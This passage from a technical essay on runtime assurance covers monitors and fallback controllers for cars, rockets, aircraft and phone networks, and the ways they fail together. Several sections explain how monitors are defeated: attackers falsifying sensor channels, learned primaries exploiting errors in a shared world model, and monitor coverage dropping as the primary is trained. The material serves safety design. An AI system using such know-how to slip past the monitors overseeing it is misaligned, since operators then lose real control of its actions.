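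The software between the sensors and the controllers can also be a single point of failure, even where the rest of the system is diverse, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) note in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They mention an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, which was caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the angle-of-attack data. This software had no differently designed backup.

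### Two states that look the same

A better monitor could have detected the false reading only if the available data differed between the safe situation and the dangerous one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that applies to every monitor in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*.

In their setting, the monitor works out before each decision which actions it will accept. They call an action viable in a given state if taking it keeps the plant safe and leaves the fallback able to recover. Take two states, x and x′, and an action that is viable in x but not in x′. For the car:

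- In state x, the gap is 52 m and the range sensor is clean.
- In state x′, the gap is 42 m and the sensor reads 10 m too long.

The reading is 52 m in both x and x′. Holding 20 m/s for another tenth of a second leaves a gap of 50 m in x and 40 m in x′. The fallback needs 40.8 m, so this action is viable only in x.

Three quantities matter. The false-admission risk α is the probability that the monitor, in state x′, accepts an action that is not viable. The refusal rate β is the probability that the monitor, in state x, refuses the good action. The third, δ, is the total variation distance between what the monitor observes in the two states. To find it, consider every event the monitor could observe, compare the event's probability in x with its probability in x′, and take the largest difference. It is 0 if the two states look identical and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. The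 theorem is that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

In x′, accepting the action is a false admission, so it happens with probability at most α. The monitor can respond only to what it observes, and the probability of any observable event is at most δ higher in x than in x′. The monitor therefore accepts the action in x with probability at most α + δ. Its refusal rate in x is β, so it accepts with probability 1 − β. Hence 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

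Suppose the designer wants a false-admission risk of at most 0.05, and the distance between the two states is 0.1. The refusal rate is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the monitor will stop the primary from continuing on at least 85% of the occasions when the road ahead is clear enough to continue.

A real monitor can reach this limit exactly. For example, the range sensor might have a poor self-test that passes 15% of the time when the sensor is clean and 5% of the time when it is muddy, with nothing else to distinguish the two states. A monitor that lets the car continue only if the self-test passes has a risk of 0.05 and a refusal rate of 0.85. No other rule using the same data can have a lower refusal rate at that risk, but a better self-test can lower it. If the self-test passes 95% of the time when the sensor is clean and 5% when it is muddy, the distance is 0.9 and the refusal rate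 drops to 0.05.

Taking more readings may not help either. Wan and colleagues show that when sensor noise follows a normal distribution, the bound on δ grows at most with the square root of the number of readings, so doubling the bound takes at least four times as many readings. If the two states produce identical data under every test the system could carry out, δ stays at 0. This happens with the muddy sensor, because its range reading is the sum of the true gap and the sensor's error. A gap of 52 with no error gives the same reading as a gap of 42 with an error of 10. Averaging a thousand readings would measure that sum more precisely but would not separate the gap from the error.

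A shared estimator can make the problem worse. The distance δ between two states depends on the data the monitor receives, and processing that data can reduce δ but never increase it. For example, the returning signal might be weaker through mud, but if the estimator discards signal strength, a monitor that receives only the estimate cannot use that difference. Even with only one range sensor, a designer can still give the monitor the raw signal.

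The theorem still allows several ways of running a system safely. One is to rule out the dangerous state by design. If the sensor never reads more than 0.5 m too long, x′ cannot occur, so the controllers don't need to detect it. This argument depends on good evidence for the 0.5 m limit, and test evidence may not cover the conditions a sensor meets in use. The investigation of flight 888T found that water could enter the angle-of-attack sensors under conditions different from those in their waterproofing tests.

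Another option is to accept only actions that are viable in every state consistent with the data. In the car, braking at 3 m/s² for the next tenth of a second is such an action. In x′ it leaves a gap of 40.0 m at 19.7 m/s, and the fallback needs 39.6 m to stop from that speed. In x the gap exceeds what the fallback needs by more. The primary can therefore stay in control even when the car's true state is unknown. The drawback is that the car may slow down sooner than necessary, because the obstacle may be further away. If no such action exists, the monitor hands control to the fallback.

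The risk in the theorem is also conditional on the dangerous state. A false-admission risk of 0.05 means that the monitor wrongly accepts the action up to 5% of the time when the sensor is muddy and the gap is 42 m, and those conditions might be rare. Wan and colleagues treat safety as a worst-case requirement, and say their list of options is incomplete for a designer who deliberately accepts some bounded risk. Such a designer could tolerate a higher α, but would need to know how often the sensor gets muddy.

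### How many false readings a monitor can survive

With several sensors, the designer can ask how many may be wrong at once. Al-Eryani (2026) answers this question for deliberate attacks in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*. The example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load between cells, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback before any cell becomes overloaded. Some of the monitor's data come from customers' handsets, which an attacker could own.

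The attacker can replace the measurements in up to q streams, or channels, with any values. Al-Eryani proves that the monitor can keep the plant safe if and only if the channels left after removing any 2q of them still determine the safety-relevant output. This output is the quantity the safety limit applies to, such as the load on one important cell. The monitor doesn't need to know the rest of the state.

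The number is 2q rather than q because the monitor can't identify which channels are false. Suppose the car had four range sensors, and two of them falsely showed 45 m when the true gap was 35 m. From the readings 45, 45, 35 and 35 m, the monitor can't distinguish a 35 m gap with the first two sensors false from a 45 m gap with the last two false, because each explanation requires two false sensors. The general proof has the same form. If a change in the state shows up on only 2q channels, the attacker can cancel it on q of them, and the other q then look like the ones under attack.

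With a fifth sensor, at least three would show the true gap, and at most two could agree on a false one. Any one sensor is enough to determine the gap, so it can still be determined after removing any four. When all sensors measure the same quantity directly, tolerating q false ones therefore requires 2q + 1 sensors in total. Three angle-of-attack sensors can thus tolerate one false reading, but on flight 888T ice caused two, in a pattern that an attacker would choose.

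The "if and only if" holds under conditions that a designer should check:

- The measurements contain no noise, and the switch takes effect without delay.
- The monitor has a correct linear model of the plant.
- The monitor may interrupt the primary only after the plant has left a set of states in which it should be free to act. A monitor that could interrupt at any time could always buy safety by never letting the primary run.
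- The same channels stay false throughout. A companion paper treats an attacker who changes channels over time, and this defeats some designs that withstand a fixed attack.
- The primary can drive the plant into the unsafe state that the false data hide. In a simulated ring of six cells it could do so with three or more actuators, but not with one or two.

If the last condition fails, the attack can't bring the system to the unsafe state, so the system may be safe even though it fails the test of removing 2q channels. Noise doesn't stop the attack, because it doesn't help to separate two situations with identical data. It does weaken the monitor's guarantee, because the monitor can no longer identify the output exactly.

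The most useful finding for a designer concerns where the false readings can come from. An attacker with handsets cannot alter a counter that the base station computes internally. Al-Eryani varied the number of such trusted counters in the six-cell network, alongside six handset channels, and calculated how many false channels the monitor could tolerate:

| Trusted counters | False channels tolerated, if any channel may be false | False channels tolerated, if only handset channels may be false |
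|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three trusted counters, knowing that the counters are sound raises the number of false handset channels the monitor can tolerate from two to six, which is every handset channel in the network. Three counters are enough to determine the whole state, so the monitor can ignore the handsets. Two are not enough, and knowing that they are sound does not raise the number. The number also depends on where the counters are placed. The monitor could tolerate two false channels with two counters in neighbouring cells, but only one with two counters on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns against turning this into a rule, because a different network could reverse it.

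The figure of six applies only if the counters are "trusted", meaning that nothing can falsify them. The calculation doesn't address whether one event could. If all three counters ran on one clock or had gone through the same faulty calibration, as the B-2's sensors had, the limit would be two, as shown in the middle column.

The number of false channels a network can tolerate is easy to overestimate. Al-Eryani repeated the test on a model fitted to 400 samples of simulated data, with an error of about 0.14%. The test gave a tolerance of three false channels for a network that could tolerate only one. Removing enough channels made some changes in the state invisible in the exact model, but they remained very faintly visible in the fitted model, so the test counted them as visible. Requiring a minimum signal strength restored the correct answer.

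If the condition fails, the monitor can still consider every state that fits the data and switch as soon as any of them is too close to the limit. Al-Eryani calls this a set-valued monitor and simulated it against an attack in a system where overload begins at a load of 1. A monitor that acted on a single state chosen by the attacker never switched, and the load reached 52.9. The set-valued monitor switched at step 13, and the load peaked at 0.58. This monitor is safe as long as the true state is among those it considers, but it sometimes switches unnecessarily, and an attacker can force it to switch at any time. For the car, a monitor that allowed for range errors of up to 10 m would brake for every obstacle at a reading of 55 m instead of 45 m, even when the readings are correct.

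Comparing the controllers with each other does not replace this check. Al-Eryani built a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched what the others expected. When one agent's report was wrong, the monitor cut that agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02. Under the sensor attack, every agent reasoned correctly from false data, and no score fell below 0.48 even though the network became heavily overloaded. The car's primary and fallback controllers would likewise agree on a gap of 45 m, because both trust the same sensors.

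### What the fallback measures after the switch

Both papers focus on the decision to switch and assume that the fallback will succeed. Wan and colleagues base this assumption on a certificate that engineers establish at design time, with some residual risk. Al-Eryani assumes a fallback that can return the plant from any recoverable state. Neither result shows that the fallback can succeed when its measurements are false.

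This makes little difference for the example car. Its fallback does not need the range reading once it has started braking, so switching early enough is sufficient. The A320's protection, by contrast, had to measure the angle of attack continuously to limit it. If the car's fallback steered around the obstacle instead of braking, it too would need the distance throughout the manoeuvre. Even if a cautious monitor switched early enough, the fallback would then still be steering by the muddy sensor.

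## Check what happens when both controllers use the same physical model

Suppose now that every sensor on the car works and the range and speed readings are exact, but the car drives onto ice. The state estimate is correct, but both controllers also need to predict what the car will do next, and on ice both predictions are wrong.

Engineers write a model of the plant as a rule that gives the next state from the present state x and the action u:

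next state = f(x, u)

For the car, f gives the distance travelled and the speed lost in the next tenth of a second for a given brake command. Its parameters include the car's mass, the friction coefficient and the maximum braking force.

### Three uses of one model

The primary may be a planner that simulates several candidate actions with f and picks the best, or a learned controller trained in a simulator built on f. In their survey of world models (learned models that predict the results of actions), Wang and colleagues note that a controller trained this way can keep the model's biases even if it never uses the model again.

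Engineers also use f to construct the recoverable set. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses a typical method, which starts from a state, applies the fallback's action, calculates the next state with f, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The starting state is recoverable if the simulated run avoids every failure and reaches a region where the fallback can keep the plant indefinitely.

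The fallback's control law may also depend on f. The example car's fallback brakes as hard as the tyres allow, which requires no model. But its developers could have programmed a fixed braking force of about 7,360 N, enough to slow a 1,500 kg car at 4.9 m/s². If passengers and luggage bring the car's mass to 1,800 kg, the same force slows it at only 4.1 m/s², and it needs 48.9 m to stop from 20 m/s rather than 40.8 m. If all three uses of f assume a mass of 1,500 kg, the primary plans to brake too late, the recoverable set includes gaps that are too short, and the fallback brakes too gently.

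Other wrong numbers have the same effect. In each row below, the model predicts a stopping distance of 40.8 m from 20 m/s, and the fallback engages at 45 m:

| Wrong number | Value in the model | True value | True stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, with a fixed braking force | 1,500 kg | 1,800 kg | 48.9 m |
| Friction coefficient | 0.5 | 0.2 | 101.9 m |
| Actuator limit (overheated brakes) | 4.9 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 50.0 m |
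| Disturbance bound (slope) | Level road | 5% downhill | 45.4 m |

The errors point in the same direction because the primary's plan, the recoverable set and the fallback all depend on how quickly the car can lose speed. If the car can brake better than the model predicts, all three are too cautious, which is safe here. In other plants, errors in either direction may be unsafe. For example, if an aircraft's control surfaces are more powerful than the model predicts, a controller tuned on that model may overcorrect and make the aircraft oscillate.

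### The car on ice

Ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2 can slow the car at only 1.96 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s is

d = v²/(2μg) = 400/(2 × 0.2 × 9.81) ≈ 102 m

The fallback engages at 45 m, as designed, and brakes as hard as the tyres allow. Ignoring delays, the car reaches the obstacle at

√(v² − 2μgD) = √(400 − 2 × 0.2 × 9.81 × 45) ≈ 14.9 m/s

or about 54 km/h, with 56% of its kinetic energy left. The highest speed from which 45 m would have been enough is √(2 × 0.2 × 9.81 × 45) ≈ 13.3 m/s, or 48 km/h.

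| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Speed at the obstacle | Highest speed from which 45 m is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.8 m | Stops in time | 21.0 m/s |
| 0.4 | 51.0 m | 6.8 m/s | 18.8 m/s |
| 0.3 | 68.0 m | 11.6 m/s | 16.3 m/s |
| 0.2 | 101.9 m | 14.9 m/s | 13.3 m/s |
| 0.1 | 203.9 m | 17.7 m/s | 9.4 m/s |

The controllers' different friction coefficients, 0.7 and 0.5, don't help here, because the friction on ice is below both.

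By the time the fallback engaged, the car had been beyond saving for 57 m, or 2.8 seconds. The calculated recoverable set didn't show this, because it still contained the car's state. About 7 m into the braking the state left the set, which the safety proof says can't happen while the fallback is in control. This contradiction is evidence that the model is wrong, but it comes far too late to act on. (Whether a monitor could detect the loss of friction in time is a question about the switch.)

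### Simulating the fallback before every action

Many newer designs, such as the model predictive shielding described in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), simulate the fallback before each action, as the F-16's collision avoidance system does. Each simulation starts from the latest measurements, so it can account for an obstacle that has just appeared, but it uses the same physical model every time. With the car 60 m from the obstacle, the monitor simulates braking at a friction coefficient of 0.5 and predicts a stop with 19 m to spare. On ice, the car would need 42 m more than the 60 m available. At ten checks a second, the monitor approves about 28 actions between the last point at which the car could have stopped in time and the point at which the fallback engages. A finer or longer simulation would not prevent this, because it would still use the wrong friction coefficient.

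*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three methods of this kind and points out that all of them evaluate the primary controller's action by simulating the fallback's manoeuvre. If that simulation is wrong, no other part of the check assesses the action.

The check becomes useful again if it simulates something other than the single best guess. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a model that explicitly includes uncertainty about the real system. A monitor that simulated braking at every friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.7 would have engaged the fallback at 102 m. The guarantee would then depend on friction not falling below 0.2, so the designer still has to choose a lower bound.

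### RSimplex: allowing for a plant that changes

RSimplex, short for Robust Simplex, uses such a bound to handle changes in the plant. Wang and colleagues (not the group that wrote the world-model survey) designed it to address physical damage, which can invalidate the original Simplex's safety envelope, their term for the recoverable set. Switching at the envelope's edge then no longer guarantees safety.

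They write the plant as

ẋ = Ax + Bu + σ

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The matrices A and B are known, and describe how the undamaged plant moves by itself and how it responds to control. Everything the model leaves out is in σ, which is small for a healthy plant and grows with damage. In their inverted pendulum, for example, a damaged wheel increases the friction on the cart, and the extra friction appears in σ.

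An uncertainty monitor estimates σ while the plant runs. Rearranging the equation gives σ = ẋ − Ax − Bu, the difference between the plant's actual motion and the motion the model predicts. The monitor calculates a smoothed version of σ from the state and the control commands, without measuring ẋ. Wang and colleagues prove that the monitor's output equals the smoothed σ whatever commands the primary controller sends, so a software fault in the primary cannot corrupt the estimate.

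RSimplex switches to the fallback under either of two conditions:

- The estimate exceeds the largest value that an undamaged plant could produce.
- The state is about to leave the safety envelope, as in the original Simplex.

The fallback then counteracts the damage with the command u = Kx − σ̂, where K is a feedback gain and σ̂ is the smoothed estimate. An alternative fallback uses L1 adaptive control, which predicts the plant's state as it runs and adjusts its own estimate of σ to reduce the prediction error. L1Simplex, the 2013 forerunner of RSimplex, is named after this method. RSimplex added the simpler Kx − σ̂ fallback, a new monitor design and coverage of nonlinear damage.

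Neither fallback cancels σ completely, because smoothing removes its fastest changes. But Wang and colleagues prove that the real state stays within a distance ε of the state an ideal, undamaged plant would have. They shrink the envelope by ε on every side, so the plant stays safe even when its state is ε away from the ideal one.

In a pendulum simulation of the design, the cart's friction coefficient rose to 10 after four seconds while the primary controller sent random commands. The monitor's estimate crossed its threshold almost immediately. With the fallback enabled, the pendulum wobbled briefly and returned to balance.

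Their other tests used a model of an aircraft's pitching motion. Over 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times, the monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, because its filter mainly passes changes slower than about 16 cycles a second and lets through only about a tenth of a signal at 150 cycles a second. The envelope rule would still trigger the switch, but the aircraft would take much longer to settle.

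The estimate also stayed below its threshold when the primary sent random commands to an undamaged aircraft. The physics had not changed, so this was correct, but it means only the envelope rule can catch a software fault. In a combined test, the primary's software failed at 0.25 seconds and the envelope rule caught it at 0.56 seconds. The aircraft was then damaged at 1 and 2 seconds, and the fallback still returned it to equilibrium.

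The guarantee still needs a bound on the damage, which the designer must choose before any damage occurs. A larger bound increases ε and shrinks the envelope, eventually to nothing. Designers can reduce ε by letting the filter pass faster changes, but this may make the controller less stable. Using several fallbacks with different gains can also help, because the plant is recoverable if its state lies in any of their envelopes.

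RSimplex also assumes that A and B are known, and its proof places no limit on the force the fallback can command. On ice, however, the car's tyres are already providing all the grip they can. An adaptive fallback would detect that the car was slowing too little and command more braking, but this would have no effect.

### A velocity range inherited from Ariane 4

A bound that is correct for one plant may be wrong for its successor. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference units, which measure its attitude and movement. One unit was active, and the flight computer was supposed to switch to the other, which ran as a standby, if the active one failed. The two units had identical hardware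 and software, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

One part of the software calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this value to a 16-bit signed integer, as the extract from the board's findings in Linköping University's *Tema TTIT62* explains. Such an integer can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 had a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and according to the findings reproduced by Ladkin (1998), this pushed the value past the limit.

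The developers had looked for this type of error and identified seven variables that might overflow in conversion. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload within 80%. They had reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

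The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This makes sense for random hardware faults, but neither unit's hardware had failed. The standby stopped first, and the active unit stopped almost immediately afterward for the same reason.

The calculation aligned the units before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running so that engineers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but its developers kept the feature for commonality with Ariane 4.

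A ground test using simulated accelerations from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. But in the full-flight simulations, engineers had replaced the real units with software models. After the accident, the board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data.

### One learned model for the primary and its shield

A learned model estimates f from recordings of the plant and may have no explicit range for a reviewer to question. Several recent designs use the same model to train the primary and to check its actions. Sharing the model lets the primary learn from simulated mistakes rather than real ones. Researchers often call the monitor and fallback together a shield.

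*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. The primary trains on short runs simulated with this model. The shield uses the same model to simulate the primary's next action followed by the fallback, and calculates a region of likely states at each step. It allows the action if every region is safe and the last one lies where the fallback is known to keep the plant safe.

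The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that, with a stated probability, the true next state lies within a certain multiple of the model's margin of error. The proof also takes the fallback and its safe region as given. In ten simulated tasks, the shielded controller had no safety violations at the end of training, but some occurred early, before the model was calibrated. In the hardest task, a hopping robot, the shield overrode the primary controller at every step.

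In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train an ensemble of models that make separate predictions, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unreliable predictions. Their safety filter learns to avoid both failures and regions of disagreement. On a simulated walking robot and a cart with a pole, it reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods tested. They state that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region treated as certain.

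Other guarantees have similar conditions. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) infers a plant's new dynamics from data when its hidden properties change. Its theorem assumes that the prediction error stays within a given bound with high probability. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) offers a hard guarantee for agents moving on a grid, and its shield makes safe predictions by simulating a model of the environment. In its review of safe model-based learning, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) finds that such methods generally need a rough model, an initial safe set and a backup controller, and that their guarantees hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

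Ice can violate these assumptions without increasing the model's predicted uncertainty. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of stops on dry roads, with the car's speed, the gap and the brake command as inputs. A car braking from 20 m/s on ice has ordinary values for all three, so the model might predict a deceleration of 6.9 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. The true deceleration is 1.96 m/s², almost 25 standard deviations away. The standard deviation is small because the model has plenty of data for those inputs, and friction is not one of them.

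In a similar test, Cao and Bansal (2026, *When World Models Lie*) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Three existing kinds of safety filter, all trained inside that world model, let the car hit an obstacle.

Two of these filters had safeguards against model error. One measured disagreement within an ensemble. This disagreement was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision. The other filter computed a score by comparing two estimates of how safe the car was. The score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both estimates came from the same wrong model and agreed with each other.

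Sharing a model also makes the two controllers more likely to err together than if their errors were independent. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A primary trained in the model may therefore learn to exploit these errors, and a shield that uses the same model will approve the resulting actions.

Cao and Bansal's method compares the model's prediction with what the cameras then show. When recent errors are larger, the monitor includes a wider range of possible states, and it evaluates the primary's action by the worst of them. In the slippery zone the error rose sharply, and the fallback steered the car clear. Cao and Bansal also tested the method by replaying recorded runs of a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, the new method rescued twice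 as many failing runs as the best existing filter.

Cao and Bansal say that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. If new runs resemble those used for calibration, their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the monitor's allowance. The method also changes only the timing of the switch to the fallback. The fallback is still trained in the wrong model, so in the slippery zone it steers a car that moves faster than any it was trained on.

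## Check what happens when both are trained on the same data

Two controllers can share training data without sharing a physical model. Suppose the example car's fallback is a second neural network rather than a fixed braking rule, and both networks learned from the same year of recorded drives. If it never snowed that year, neither network learned from any examples of driving on snow, and neither did a monitor trained on the same recordings.

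### Three components from one dataset

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a primary, a monitor and a fallback on a single dataset. In offline reinforcement learning, a controller learns from the rewards and costs in existing recordings, so it never has to risk a crash by experimenting. Each record contains a state, an action, the next state and any safety violation. The method has five steps:

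1. Start with K₀, the set of all states that are not themselves violations.
2. Shrink the set repeatedly with the rule Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ), where Pre(Kₖ) contains the states from which some action is certain to lead into Kₖ. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the plant can stay safe for k more steps. The recordings cover only some states, so a neural network estimates how much of the recorded behaviour at each state leads back into the set. The method keeps a state if the estimate is at least 0.1, or if a recording shows k safe steps after it.
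3. Train the monitor, a pair of networks that estimate the probability that an action leads safely into the set. An action passes if the lower of the two estimates is at least 0.99.
4. Train the primary to imitate the best-rewarded fifth of the low-cost runs.
5. Train a cost predictor for the fallback. When the monitor rejects the primary's action, the fallback compares that action with nine random variations of it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

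In simulation, this method kept the average cost within the limit on all 17 robot and driving tasks. Wang and Zhang also tested it on a problem with a known answer, steering a car around a circular obstacle. The set it learned from 200,000 recorded steps overlapped the correct one by 99.3% and wrongly included 0.42% of the unsafe states.

They also prove a theorem about the learned set. Let C be a set of safe states, and suppose that at every state in C at least a fraction α of the recorded behaviour keeps the plant safely in C. Let the network's estimates be at most ε₊ too high and at most ε₋ too low, and let p be the threshold for keeping a state, here 0.1. If each action always has the same result in a given state, and

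ε₊ < p ≤ α − ε₋

then the learned set keeps all of C and, in the limit of many rounds, contains only states from which the plant can stay safe forever. A doomed state has no safe action, so its true fraction is 0, and the network discards it as long as the estimate is less than 0.1 too high.

The error bounds must hold at every state still in the set, including states far from any recording, where there is no data to check them. The theorem also covers only the set, so it doesn't rule out further errors by the monitor's two networks, and nothing certifies the fallback's action. If all ten candidates are bad, the fallback still takes one. The candidates are variations on the primary's action, so if the primary proposes holding its speed, there may be no hard-braking candidate.

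If every recording comes from a dry road, the learned set includes the state of a car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle. The monitor accepts actions that lead to that state, and the cost predictor forecasts no collision. On ice, all three are wrong because the recordings include no icy roads.

The tests could not reveal this because they used the same simulated tasks as the recordings. More recordings of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, since training the set and the monitor on a quarter of the data gave similar results on three of the tasks. The conditions the data cover matter more than the amount, and *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies robots with a separate recovery controller, notes that this coverage limits how good a controller trained offline can be.

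### Missing conditions and wrong simulators

A monitor can sometimes detect that a situation is missing from its training data. The monitor in *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) predicts both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that prediction. It hands control to a recovery controller if the risk is high or the evidence is limited. With this monitor, a real robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session, compared with 32 when the monitor used risk alone.

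The monitor was still less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, detecting 57% of unsafe runs with new objects on the table and a different cable layout, down from 82%. The recovery controller can inherit the monitor's errors, because its training reward is the negative of the risk that the monitor predicts. If the monitor underestimates a danger, the recovery controller is rewarded for moving towards it, although imitating human demonstrations limits how far it goes. The reward does not include the uncertainty estimate. In an unfamiliar state, the monitor may therefore correctly hand control to a recovery controller that has no experience of that state either. Shithil and Liu say that they cannot guarantee zero violations, because both components learn from finite data.

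An error in a simulator is harder to detect than a gap, because the networks have plenty of examples and all of them are wrong. Suppose a simulator models brakes that reach full force in 0.08 s, but the real ones take 0.3 s when cold. At 20 m/s the car travels 6 m in 0.3 s, more than the fallback's margin of 4.2 m. A primary, a monitor and a fallback that all trained in this simulator have trained on thousands of successful late stops. The next late stop will resemble those examples, so an uncertainty estimate will probably stay low.

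Developers can add examples of failures, but they have to decide which failures to include. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected some examples in simulation by adding noise to the primary's actions, aiming to match the failures they expected during later training. On a real robot arm, a person steered the arm into failures it was likely to meet. Compared with the same training without a monitor or fallback, failures fell by 43.6% in simulation and 73.1% on the real arm. Neither figure measures how the system handles failures that nobody expected. The paper's theorem assumes that the recovery controller very probably finds a safe action "for any state", which would include those failures.

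Giving the monitor its own data does not always solve the problem. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a monitor trained only on runs of a cautious safety controller. If that controller never grasps a bag, the monitor's data will contain few examples of dragging the bag along the table, which is the sort of action the monitor will have to judge when the primary is running. The monitor's data need to cover both the primary's actions and conditions missing from the primary's own data.

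### How often trained models make the same mistakes

Most of the measurements come from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. They counted only the questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. To get a chance level, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. The first two rows below are from Kim and colleagues and the other two from Kohli:

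| Models | Measure | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 models, 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 349 models, 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.127 | 0.423 |
| 9 models, 1,000 items | Mean correlation between two models' errors | 0.060 | 0.391 |
| 9 models, 1,000 items | Items that all nine got wrong | Fewer than 1 if independent | 51 |

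With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, a standard formula makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2). Some of the 51 items may be debatable, since a third of the sample came from the items on which people disagreed most. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

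The measure in the first two rows says nothing about how often both models are wrong, which is what matters most for a pair of controllers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured that for 15 models judging whether statements were true. If two models wrongly accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

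p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models' verdicts, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models made so many errors that correlation accounted for only about half of their joint errors.

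Controllers should fail far less often, which makes correlation more important. If each fails on 1 occasion in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail together on 1 occasion in a million. With a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives 361 in a million, and with 0.26 it gives 261. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by changing the model family would therefore remove over a quarter of the joint failures, but the rate would still be hundreds of times higher than if the failures were independent.

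These correlations are only illustrative and should not be used in a safety case for a car. Unlike a language model that answers a question once, a controller acts many times a second and can often correct a small error at the next step. Kim and colleagues also related shared errors to company, architecture and size rather than to training data, so their study does not show how much of the overlap the data caused. The finding that a different developer or architecture is poor evidence of independence does apply to controllers, as it does to programs that separate teams write from one specification. Two controllers for one vehicle may even share more training data than two language models do, if both learned from the same fleet's logs.

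How often models fail together also depends heavily on the type of task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) looked at how often all the models in a group were wrong at once. For open-ended maths and code, estimates from pairwise correlations were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. For multiple-choice tests, the rate of joint failure was close to zero. A designer whose primary, monitor and fallback are all learned should therefore measure how often all three fail together, because pairwise checks may miss much of the risk. Work on perception is closer to control, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics for systems that run several object detectors side by side.

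### When training the primary makes the monitor less effective

A monitor can become less effective even if it shares no data with the primary and nobody changes it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, appear to have been the first to show this in simulated driving. They saved a learned driver at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor. The monitor had no learned parts. It used lidar, a laser range sensor that the driver did not use, and braked when an obstacle came within a calculated stopping distance.

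Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each recorded run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash. They call the fraction of crashes it prevented its coverage. In heavy traffic, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
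| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

At one traffic level, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second on its own but 18% more with the monitor. With the monitor, it also did worse than the second at the other three traffic levels, and it averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre across all four. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same since the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

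To see how this can happen, imagine that the primary causes two kinds of hazard. The monitor catches 90% of the easy kind and 20% of the hard kind. The invented numbers below are hazards over some fixed distance:

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Coverage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
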